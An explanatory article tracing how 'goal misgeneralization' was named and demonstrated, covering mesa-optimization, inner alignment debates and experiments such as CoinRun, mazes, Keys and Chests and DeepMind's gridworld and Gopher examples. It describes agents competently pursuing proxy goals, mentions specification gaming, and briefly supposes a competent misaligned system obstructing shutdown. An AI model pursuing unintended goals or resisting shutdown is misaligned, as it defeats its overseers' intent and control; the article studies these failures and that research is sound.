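# Goal misgeneralization: how an alignment problem was named and demonstrated, 2021 to 2022

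## Inner alignment, objective robustness and the choice of a name, 2019 to 2022

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct. The standard example is an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin.

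Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Shah, Varma and colleagues presented further cases from DeepMind in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Both papers belong to AI alignment, the field concerned with AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The idea predates both papers, and much of the discussion between 2019 and 2022 was about what goes wrong in a case like CoinRun. The choice of name depended on the answer.

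### Why a correct reward leaves the goal open

The CoinRun agent learned by reinforcement learning. A program plays the game repeatedly, a reward function assigns a number to each step, and the training algorithm adjusts a neural network so that it collects more reward. The result is a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In CoinRun the reward is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, as the designers intended.

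That still does not settle what the policy will do on levels unlike the training levels. Suppose a second reward function, R′, gives the same number as the true one, R, at every step the agent takes in training. Then a training run on R′, with the same random choices, would have produced the same network as the run on R, because the algorithm never receives a number that differs. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave a small example. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red, and it earns 1 for reaching a door. On those mazes "reach a door" and "reach something red" come to the same thing. Now put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may go to the blue doors, or it may go, just as reliably, to the red objects. (It may also simply get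 lost.)

Reaching doors is the intended goal here: the designers want it, and the reward function correctly rewards it. Reaching red things is a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. The mazes with blue doors are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the ones in training. Most real uses of AI involve some shift of this kind, since developers can rarely collect training data that cover every situation in which a system will be used.

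The goal a policy ends up following depends partly on chance and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect policies to follow proxies often, because a proxy may rest on simpler features than the intended goal or may offer more frequent signs of progress. For the failure to occur, they say, training must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training and then diverge from it. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, which is a reason for concern but also means that the conditions alone predict very little. The basic account has hardly changed since. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still defines the problem by a proxy goal that encourages similar behaviour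 in training and different behaviour in deployment.

Specification gaming can look much like goal misgeneralization from the outside. In specification gaming, the designers got the reward or the instruction wrong, and the system scores well on it in a way they did not want. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by the feedback, which is incorrect in specification gaming but only underspecified in goal misgeneralization, where several goals fit it. Langosco and colleagues give a practical check in a footnote. A system that games its reward earns a lot of it while misbehaving, whereas a misgeneralizing system does badly by the reward function that trained it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can also occur together, if designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from what they specified.

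### Mesa-optimizers and the analogy with evolution

Public discussion of related worries goes back at least to 2016, but the vocabulary of the later debate comes largely from Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search for a working design was done by its designer and not by the cap. A training algorithm is an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of a network. The trained network usually is not, but it would be if training gave it a planning procedure of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

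The paper therefore distinguishes two alignment problems. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the designers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-optimizer's own objective match the training objective. When Hubinger explained the paper on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, he emphasized the same distinction between the loss function developers train a model on and the objective the model learns to follow internally.

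Why would training produce a network that searches? The paper has a toy model. Suppose an environment comes in N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy, and measure optimization in bits, one for each halving of the space of candidates. Training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) of them, and training must spread the remaining P − f(x) across all N versions, while the network can put its whole x into the version in front of it. Each version therefore gets

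(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in all. As N grows the first term shrinks, so a larger x pays off, and diverse tasks should favour networks that search. The authors say themselves that this rests on many questionable simplifications. They also chose to offer theory and not demonstrations, since they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

Hubinger and colleagues' main illustration was human evolution. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms that pass on more of their genes. It produced human brains, which plan and search, but people mostly plan for other things, and some decide not to have children. Langosco and colleagues reuse the comparison, with food and love as the proxy goals. Hubinger and colleagues warn in a footnote that they do not expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny, and call it an evocative analogy and, to some extent,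 an existence proof. They also note that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, while training sets a network's parameters directly. It is not obvious that humans are mesa-optimizers in the strict sense, since nobody has found a part of the brain that stores an objective function for the rest to maximize. Hubinger later said that he would probably count humans as mesa-optimizers, but as a non-central case.

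The passage in "Risks from Learned Optimization" that mattered most for goal misgeneralization describes a mesa-optimizer that does well in training and then meets new situations, where "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not." Read alone, the quoted words do not require the system to perform an internal search. The authors assumed that search is enough to make coherent objectives likely, but said they did not know whether it was necessary or sufficient.

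### Separating failures of capability from failures of objective

Two months later, Mikulik (2019) developed this idea into a separate framing in *2-D Robustness*. A system can do badly in a new situation because it no longer acts sensibly, which is now called a capability generalization failure, or because it remains competent but achieves something other than what its training rewarded. Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, how well performance holds up outside training. Mikulik proposed two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", and concluded that more robustness is not always better. A system that fails to act sensibly may be preferable to a competent one with the wrong objective, which might, for instance, obstruct attempts to shut it down.

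Mikulik conceded that nobody had an obvious way to measure the two axes. In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. Another offered robots that plan by search and do poorly in new settings because the search is too hard for them, but admitted that one could always redescribe such a robot as competently pursuing some odd reward. The same commenter argued that the distinction was still useful in practice. People can often tell incompetence from a wrong aim, for example by fine-tuning the system and seeing how quickly it improves, and the difference matters because larger models may fix the incompetence but make the wrong aim worse.

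The framing lacked a concrete example. In September 2019 Hubinger proposed training an agent on mazes with a green arrow at the end, then moving the arrow in larger mazes to see whether the agent went to the arrow or to the end. Days later Matthew Barnett suggested a maze with keys and chests in which the agent earns reward only for opening chests. Collecting every key works well when keys are scarce in training, but an agent that keeps doing so when keys are plentiful has learned the wrong goal. Nobody had yet run either experiment, and Langosco and colleagues later built versions of both. Hubinger worried that the result could be trivial, because if two rewards are exactly equal in training, it is unsurprising that the agent sometimes follows the wrong one. He wanted an environment natural enough to suggest that the problem arises without such a contrived setup.

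Hubinger also thought that an agent needed some internal search to have an objective that could fail to generalize. Rohin Shah, who was then working on a similar proposal at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, disagreed. He argued that learned rules of thumb that look nothing like search could generalize well enough to new situations. A small network without search could learn to head for the nearest key, and it would look like a key-maximizer from the outside. By early 2020, some participants wanted to talk about "malign generalization" instead of mesa-optimizers.

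### What "inner alignment" should mean

By this time people were using "inner alignment" both narrowly, to mean that a mesa-optimizer's objective matches the training objective, and broadly, to mean that a model's goals generalize as intended, regardless of how the model works internally. Hubinger himself had encouraged the broad sense by writing in 2019 that inner alignment fails when a model's capabilities generalize but its objective does not.

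In November 2020 he chose the narrow sense of inner alignment and called the broad one objective robustness. By his definitions, a system avoids harmful actions if it has intent alignment (its apparent objective is good for humans) and capability robustness (it pursues that objective well in new situations). Intent alignment follows from outer alignment plus objective robustness, which holds when the system's apparent objective stays aligned with the training objective. Inner alignment is one way to get objective robustness, for models that are mesa-optimizers. A model that runs no search can have objective robustness without inner alignment. Shah welcomed the clarity but was unsure about separating capability robustness from objective robustness. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, with no clean divide between the two.

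The "apparent objective" in this scheme is what Hubinger and colleagues had called the behavioural objective, the goal a system appears from its behaviour to pursue, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. Formally, it is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Langosco, Koch and their co-authors released the first version of their paper in May 2021, and in June they published a separate discussion of terminology that showed how much trouble this definition causes.

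Any system, even a bottle cap, can be said to have a behavioural objective. If the objective is inferred by assuming that the system acts optimally, the result can always be "do whatever this policy does", which only describes the policy again. No system could then fail at its own objective, so there would be no capability failures. Allowing for mistakes requires someone to decide which behaviour is a mistake and which is a strange preference. Inferring the objective from a limited set of observations does not help either, because many objectives fit those observations and imply different behaviour in the next situation. The team concluded that failures lie on a spectrum. They found it more natural to say that the CoinRun agent had learned to get through levels but had learned the wrong place to go, though one could insist that it never acquired the capability of pursuing coins.

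Their discussion set out two framings of the problem. In the objective-focused framing, which they traced to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, researchers first look for a training objective that would be right in every situation, then ask whether the model's internal objective matches it. The case for this framing is strongest if capable models will plan flexibly around goals they represent internally and if researchers can learn to read those goals, because the goals would then predict behaviour in untested situations. If models are instead bundles of rules of thumb that worked in training, asking what their objective is may not help much.

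The generalization-focused framing, which the team credited to Shah, requires first good behaviour on the training distribution and then a guarantee that the model never behaves catastrophically on any input. It makes no assumption about what is inside the model. It also places fewer demands on the training objective, because the scores a reward function would give to situations outside training do not affect the network that training produces. Shah strongly preferred this framing, but noted that his agreement was not independent evidence, since the description drew on his own talks. The second requirement is the weak point, because it sets a very demanding standard and someone still has to define what counts as acceptable.

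A forum commenter who writes as abergal replied that "inner alignment" should take the broad meaning, with "mesa-optimization failures" as the label for the special case. This would leave open whether the broad kind of failure can be catastrophic without a mesa-optimizer, a question the narrow usage partly prejudges. Demski (2021), in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, proposed nearly the opposite. Abram Demski read Hubinger's scheme as resting on the belief that the worst outcomes would be intentional, and proposed to define intent alignment by the mesa-objective, the goal a model actually uses in its search, rather than by its behaviour. Outer and inner alignment would then yield intent alignment directly, and objective robustness would move to the generalization-focused route, a separate path to the same end. This avoids the bottle-cap problem, but only if mesa-objectives exist. Shah doubted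 that real systems would have them in the usual sense, and accepted the term only if it meant whatever the system is trying to do. He later added that a behavioural definition can be relaxed to require acceptable behaviour only on inputs reasonably likely to occur, and that he could not see how to relax a definition based on mesa-objectives in the same way.

### From "objective robustness failure" to "goal misgeneralization"

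The 2021 experiments showed mainly what the agents did, so they could not settle whether mesa-objectives exist. The team therefore avoided the term "inner alignment", which many readers would have taken as a claim to have demonstrated mesa-optimization for the first time. They used "objective robustness failures" instead, but said openly that they were not satisfied with it. The term also appears in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an abstract by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey for a 2021 conference.

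Shah proposed "goal misgeneralization", and the Langosco paper used the new name when it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. According to the paper, the name was changed to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. In machine learning, "objective" ordinarily means the function that training optimizes, so "objective robustness failure" could suggest a fault in the reward even though the term described failures in which the reward had no fault.

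Both 2022 papers say that goal misgeneralization does not require mesa-optimization, but they relate the two differently. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization, in which the model searches using an explicitly represented objective. Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct behaviours that can overlap, which seems more careful. A mesa-optimizer might have learned exactly the intended goal, so that nothing has misgeneralized, and still be dangerous because of the means it uses, like a prediction system that makes its forecasts come true. Langosco and colleagues add that on a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, its misaligned form and goal misgeneralization may turn out to be the same thing. They preferred a term that ties the failure to research on generalization and does not depend on agreement about what counts as optimization.

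## The first demonstrations: CoinRun, mazes and keys, 2021 to 2022

The CoinRun experiment came out of the 2021 AI Safety Camp, a programme for AI safety research projects. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco had independently proposed demonstrating the failure, and their teammate Lee Sharkey thought of using CoinRun. The first version of the paper, from May 2021, contained the experiments but only an informal notion of an agent's goal. David Krueger joined afterwards and proposed the formal definition in the July 2022 conference version. A January 2023 revision is more cautious in places. The CoinRun result, for example, now "suggests" rather than "demonstrates" that the agent learned to move right.

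Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, a benchmark suite whose games generate new levels automatically. Their agents saw only the pixels of the current frame and had no memory of earlier ones. The team trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, usually on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. One run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. In most experiments, the team then tested the agents on altered levels of a kind they had not seen in training.

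The large number of levels provides varied training, the first of the paper's two conditions for goal misgeneralization. With too little variety, agents tend to memorize sequences of moves and fail in new levels. The second condition is a suitable proxy, which is necessary because the agent is assumed to earn a high reward in training, so whatever it pursues must go along with the reward there. The two conditions are not sufficient, since an agent could have learned to seek the coin from the same levels.

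### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The standard game already puts the coin at the far right, so Langosco and colleagues could use the training levels unchanged. For the test, they put the coin at a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally collected the coin only when it happened to run or jump into it on its way to the end of the level.

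In 2021 the team also tested an agent that Jacob Hilton and colleagues had trained and published for an earlier study of how such networks process images. It also ignored the coin, although it had not been trained to demonstrate this behaviour. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues distinguished this behaviour from a capability generalization failure, which they produced in the same game by changing the contrast of the agent's input images.

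To test how much it takes to prevent the failure, the team trained more agents with the coin at a random location in a small share of the training levels. They counted a run as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end, and as a capability failure if it died or got stuck before reaching either. Randomizing 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, to about a third of its earlier rate by one reader's estimate from the 2021 chart, and larger shares reduced it further. The same reader noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share grew, and suggested that the agent might have learned that running right was not enough but was not yet competent at anything more complicated.

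Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network that did have a memory. They trained ten agents from different random starting points and evaluated each on 1,000 episodes. When the coin was always at the end of the level in training, their agents typically ignored it in the test too. They also tested a different remedy, which was to vary the coin's position in every training level. Varying it within the last 20% of the level was enough to make agents go for the coin wherever it lay in the test, including the stretch to the left where it had never been in training. This is stronger evidence of a corrected goal than the 2% result, because the agents in that experiment had already met some levels like those in the test.

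The DeepMind team used almost 100 million training levels, about a thousand times as many as the original experiment, and the failure still occurred. More levels do not help if the coin is in the same place in all of them. In both experiments, varying the coin's position helped because it separated the coin from the end of the level, and the researchers knew in advance that this was the feature to vary.

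The two teams also tested whether the agent ignores the coin completely, and got slightly different results. An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the number it collects has to be compared with the number it would collect without seeing them. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Their agent missed it less often than that, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level, so the coin seems to have had some small influence on what the agent did. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and ran their agent again. It earned nearly the same reward as before, which suggests that it had been collecting coins by chance.

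These findings need not conflict, because the agents and the rules for placing the coin were different. *CoinRun* (2023), a later rerun of the experiment, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than a policy that moved and jumped to the right at random. It considers it plausible that the agent did better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck, which would have nothing to do with seeking coins. Even with a "low" test reward, an agent pursuing the wrong goal in CoinRun can collect the coin more than half the time, because the coin so often lies on its way.

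### Mazes and keys

The first maze experiment was a version of one Hubinger proposed in 2019. In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese, which normally lies at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then tested it with the cheese at random positions. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

On its own, this repeats the CoinRun result with a location as the proxy instead of a direction. Krueger proposed a more informative follow-up, in which the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, and the team made the region larger from one agent to the next. Once the region covers more than the corner itself, going to the corner no longer always finds the cheese, so the reward distinguishes the two goals. The agents did better in the test as the region grew, but they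 kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the team found somewhat surprising. This partly answers Hubinger's worry about a trivial result, since the proxy persisted although the two rewards did not agree exactly. It is not clear why a modest spread of positions was enough in DeepMind's version of CoinRun but not in the maze.

In the second maze experiment, the agent trained on mazes with a yellow diagonal line at a random place, so it could not learn to rely on the line's position. It earned the reward by reaching the line. In the test it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. The 2021 version used a yellow gem in training and a yellow star and a red gem in the test, and the agent again almost always followed the colour.

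The paper notes that this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things. The reward was correct in training in either case, so the experiment is better evidence about inductive bias than about failure. The bias may also be less general than a preference for colour over shape, since *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning* later traced the behaviour to an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

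In Keys and Chests, the environment that Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019, the proxy never matched the reward perfectly, unlike in the coin and cheese experiments. The agent uses up one key for each chest it opens, and only the chests earn a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training but twice as many keys as chests in the test, so half of the test keys were useless.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and left chests unopened. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, and suggests that the agent may have learned it because picking up keys gave more frequent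 signs of progress than opening chests.

This is a less clear example of goal misgeneralization than CoinRun. Average reward was much lower in the test than in training, but collecting spare keys does not by itself stop the agent from opening every chest. It only delays the reward, which matters because the training algorithm gives slightly less weight to later rewards. One reader in 2021 wondered whether "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" would describe the agent equally well. That description does not easily explain the episodes in which the agent tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

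According to the conference paper, the behaviour was consistent across the experiments over ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run. The team did not claim to have shown how common the problem is. The 2021 version lists as a limitation that the experiments show only that such failures exist, not that they will occur in problems of practical interest.

### What the actor and the critic learned

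A goal other than "move right" could also explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour. In training, the coin lay next to a wall at the end of the level, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall. To distinguish between the two goals, Langosco and colleagues used the fact that PPO trains two components, an actor and a critic, which shared most of one network in their agents. The actor, or policy, chooses the moves. The critic estimates the reward still to come, and the training algorithm uses these estimates to judge whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the critic does not affect what the agent does.

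If the critic had learned to value the end of the level, the actor might have learned to do what the critic rated highly. In 2021 the team investigated this with tools from *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study by Hilton and colleagues, which had found that the critic of a CoinRun agent seemed to value the coin. When the team applied the tools to levels with a moved coin, the critic generally no longer assigned the coin positive value. The features inside the network were harder to interpret, because those that responded to coins now also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive.

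Hilton replied that the behaviour was not in doubt and that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but had reservations about the analysis. The published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which looks slightly different, so the test was further out of distribution than the team had realized. The team had also used the altered levels twice, first to select which directions in the network's activity to examine and then to measure their effect on the critic. A direction that represents coins might have had some effect on the critic's estimate, but too little to be selected. Hilton suggested selecting the directions on ordinary levels and measuring their effect on the altered ones.

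The conference paper has a more direct test. The team showed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and compared its estimates. The critic had misgeneralized too. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or in the middle, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, although the paper notes that the coin might still matter somewhat.

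Then they made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back after passing through, but the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. This supports "move right" over "go to the wall" as a description of what the actor does, although the wall better describes what the critic assigns high value to. The paper calls the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

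This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to learn an agent's goal by looking inside it. The critic is the obvious place to look, since it assigns value to situations, but here it would have misled them about what the agent was going to do. The paper points out that such a mismatch could cause failures even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. However, the space beyond the wall was new to both components, so the experiment does not show that they disagreed about anything the agent had encountered in training.

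### Agents, devices and a formal definition

The discussion of behavioural objectives left the problem that if any behaviour can count as pursuing some goal, then no failure is a failure of capability. The conference paper's answer comes from Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018), who compare two kinds of explanation for what a system does. The system can be explained as an agent, which acts to achieve some goal, or as a device, which follows a fixed rule and has no goal.

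Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the system observed and did in one episode. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is a prior, which says how plausible each reward function or device is before anyone has seen the behaviour. P(τ | d) is the probability that device d would produce the trajectory. Calculating P(τ | R) requires a model of how an agent with reward R behaves. A common choice is to make a trajectory's probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that trajectories with more reward are more likely. Langosco and colleagues define a policy as undergoing goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and P(τ | agent) is greater than P(τ | device) on average over its trajectories there. Bayes' rule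 then gives each goal the agent might be pursuing a probability proportional to P(τ | R) · η(R).

This partly solves the difficulty. One can still invent a reward function for "do whatever this policy does", but it is one among many and the prior need not give it much weight, while a simple device may explain the same behaviour better. However, somebody has to choose the priors, and the conclusion can depend on that choice.

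Orseau, who joined the project late, tested the definition in a gridworld of 20 by 20 squares. Each agent's goal was to reach a particular square, and all the possible goals were equally likely in advance. The devices were lookup tables that pick a move according to the kind of cell in front of them (empty, wall, start or goal). Both agents and devices could also make random moves. The test used four types of path. In the first, the policy takes the shortest route to a goal in its usual place. In the second, which represents goal misgeneralization, it takes the shortest route to that place although the goal is now elsewhere. In the third, which represents a capability generalization failure, it moves at random for 50 steps unless it meets the one route it has memorized, which it then follows. In the fourth, a robust policy takes the shortest route to the goal wherever the goal is.

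| Type of path | Log-probability if an agent | Log-probability if a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | −5.7 | −20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | −14.1 | −30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability generalization failure | −72 | −69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | −10.5 | −30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method gives the misgeneralizing path and the robust path the same probability of coming from an agent. It rates the wandering path about 14 times as likely to come from a device as from an agent. The reward then separates goal misgeneralization from robust behaviour, since only the robust policy reaches the goal in its new position.

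The researchers constructed these paths rather than taking them from trained networks, and they designed the misgeneralizing ones to match what they had seen in the maze experiments. The devices could not respond to their position on the grid, so they had little chance of imitating a direct route to a distant square. The result shows only that the definition sorts clear cases correctly.

Applying the method to a game such as CoinRun would be much harder. The team says that useful priors over goals are generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. The most realistic model of P(τ | R) would involve training an agent on each candidate reward and recording what it does, which the team also calls intractable in practice. Systems made up of several agents do not fit naturally into the division. The team computed the two probabilities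 only for the gridworld, so the judgement that the CoinRun agent pursues a goal is based on people watching it play and on tests like the permeable wall.

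## DeepMind's wider definition and new examples, October 2022

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning agents by comparing how well a goal and a fixed rule explain what an agent does. In October 2022, Shah and colleagues defined it for any system that learns from data, including a language model that learns a task from a few examples. Their definition excludes systems that lack the skills to pursue the goal their designers intended.

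### What the definition requires

A neural network with parameters θ computes a function f_θ from inputs to outputs. The inputs and outputs are observations and actions for a game-playing agent, and a prompt and its continuation for a language model. Training selects θ using a scoring function that measures how well f_θ does on the training data. Suppose two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, score equally well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. If training happens to produce the one that does badly on the test data, the model has misgeneralized.

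Any failure of generalization fits that description, even one in which the model produces nonsense. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the test situation but its behaviour there fits some other goal. They count a model as capable if tuning it to do the task would be quick compared with training a new model from scratch. Tuning can mean rewriting the prompt or training the model briefly on a small amount of data.

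An appendix describes a hypothetical flight-booking system that scores each flight on its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, with a weight for each feature. The intended weights are [−1, −5, −3], meaning the user dislikes all three, especially stops. The training data place four constraints on the weights. Both the intended weights and [1, −5, 2] satisfy all four, and the system learns the second set. It correctly penalises stops but favours expensive flights and night flights.

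The flights below are an added illustration, with cost in arbitrary units.

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Intended score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive, direct, by day | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Cheap, one stop, by day | 1 | 1 | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| Cheap, direct, by day | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Expensive, direct, by night | 3 | 0 | 1 | −6 | 5 |

If the choice is between the first two flights, both sets of weights favor the direct one, and nobody notices a problem. If it is between the cheap day flight and the expensive night flight, the user would take the day flight, but the system books the night flight. The paper assumes that the system could quickly be tuned to serve the user's real preferences, so the case meets the definition.

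### Whether the CoinRun agent was capable of pursuing coins

The new definition makes it possible to test the objection that the CoinRun agent never learned to pursue coins. The test would measure how much extra training the agent needs, on levels with the coin moved, before it goes for the coin. The agent can already run, jump and dodge monsters, so it would probably need much less training than a new agent would. A commenter on "2-D Robustness" had suggested the same kind of test.

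However, Shah and colleagues did not run that test on CoinRun or on any of their other trained models. The DeepMind agents that did go for the coin had trained with the coin in varied positions from the start. Their behavior shows that an agent can learn the intended goal, but not how quickly the misgeneralizing agent could switch to it.

The idea of capability comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained solutions with subtle bugs than when the solutions were correct, and the gap grew with model size. The paper describes this as misalignment because the model could evidently write the better code. Buggy prompts may have been unfamiliar enough to impair its performance, but the paper argues that this is unlikely to matter much because Codex had seen plenty of poor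 code in training. Part of the argument also depends on the assumption that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to detect an instruction to write correct code.

The definition leaves two things to judgement. It sets no threshold for "quickly", though most trained networks will learn a related task faster than an untrained one, and it does not restrict what counts as "some other goal". Langosco and colleagues had produced a capability failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the images. If brief training on such images restored the agent's performance, the agent would have been "capable" all along, and an observer could invent a goal to fit whatever it had done. The agents-and-devices definition at least includes a prior that can count against far-fetched goals.

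*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later dropped the reference to tuning. It defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent behaves optimally for the training objective U throughout training, but in new situations behaves optimally for a different objective, Ũ, and very badly by the standard of U. Treating competence as optimal pursuit of the wrong goal makes the definition precise but also far stricter, because real agents seldom behave optimally.

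The distinction matters in practice because a fix for one failure can worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one learned model that predicts the outcomes of its actions and another that estimates how rewarding those outcomes are. Improving the predictions helps if they are poor, but it can make matters worse if the reward model has a systematic bias, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

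### Shields, trees, needless questions and a bad guide

In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time a monster chasing it touches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and the contact destroys both the monster and the shield. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and another on episodes of 100, then ran both for 200. Both collected shields while monsters remained. Once the monsters were gone, the agent trained on longer episodes switched almost entirely to apples, but the one trained on shorter episodes kept collecting many useless shields. Shields had mattered much more in the short episodes, and that agent had little experience of the game without monsters. The agent in Keys and Chests similarly collected surplus keys.

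In Tree Gridworld, the agent never stops learning, so there is no separate test phase. It earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first it chops so slowly that chopping faster always earns more reward. Once skilled, it chops trees faster than they regrow and drives them extinct, although it would have earned more by chopping sustainably. Shah and colleagues treat everything before a given moment as training and everything after it as the test, so goal misgeneralization can still occur under continual learning.

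The trees eventually return and the agent recovers. This is the closest the paper comes to showing that a misgeneralizing agent can learn the intended goal. The agent could never have recovered in a slightly different environment where extinct trees stayed extinct. But it is hard to tell whether this agent had the wrong goal or just too little foresight.

The other new example the team designed uses Gopher, a DeepMind language model, without any reinforcement learning on the task. The team gave it a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown variables, so Gopher had to ask the user for their values before it could answer. It then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked at least one question, such as "What's 6?", before giving the answer. Capability would have been very easy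 to test in this case, since rewriting the prompt counts as tuning. One could add an example with no unknowns and see whether the needless questions stop.

The agent that followed a bad guide came from earlier work at DeepMind on cultural transmission, or learning by watching others. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the Cultural General Intelligence Team trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It received a reward of +1 for each sphere visited in the right order and -1 for each wrong one. The order changed between episodes, and with five spheres a random guess would be right one time in twelve. During training, an expert bot that knew the order was present for part of each episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and to repeat its route after it had gone.

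The agent also followed the bot when the bot's route was wrong. Shah and colleagues paired it with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a very bad order. The agent did far worse than a policy that moves at random, even though it received the rewards as input and could in principle have detected the problem. This example is open to the capability objection, however, because the agent could not solve the task without a bot in the original experiments. To succeed, it would have had to ignore the anti-expert and find the order by trial and error, and nobody showed that it could quickly learn to do that.

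Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) presented the work to a wider audience in a blog post of 7 October, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. They opened with the anti-expert example, illustrated with animations, and pointed out that they had not designed the behaviour. The cultural transmission team had already reported it in March as "objective misgeneralisation", and found it unsurprising in an agent that had encountered only near-perfect experts.

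Most of the other examples took some work, which the team described, partly from memory, in a forum post, *More examples of goal misgeneralization*. In Monster Gridworld, the agent at first ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. At another stage the agent moved almost at random, probably because apples and shields were too densely packed for planning to help. Tree Gridworld was meant to have shields too, but the team could not find an algorithm that learned the task and eventually removed them. The Gopher example worked immediately once somebody thought that a model might come to treat gathering information as valuable in itself.

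The paper leaves out many other attempts to produce examples. In one, the team suspected that a language model set up to summarize news might invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it was competently pursuing a goal. These failed attempts are evidence against treating the published examples as typical. One commenter concluded that competent misgeneralization is possible but not the default. An author agreed for the systems of 2022 but expected this to change as systems became more general and competent.

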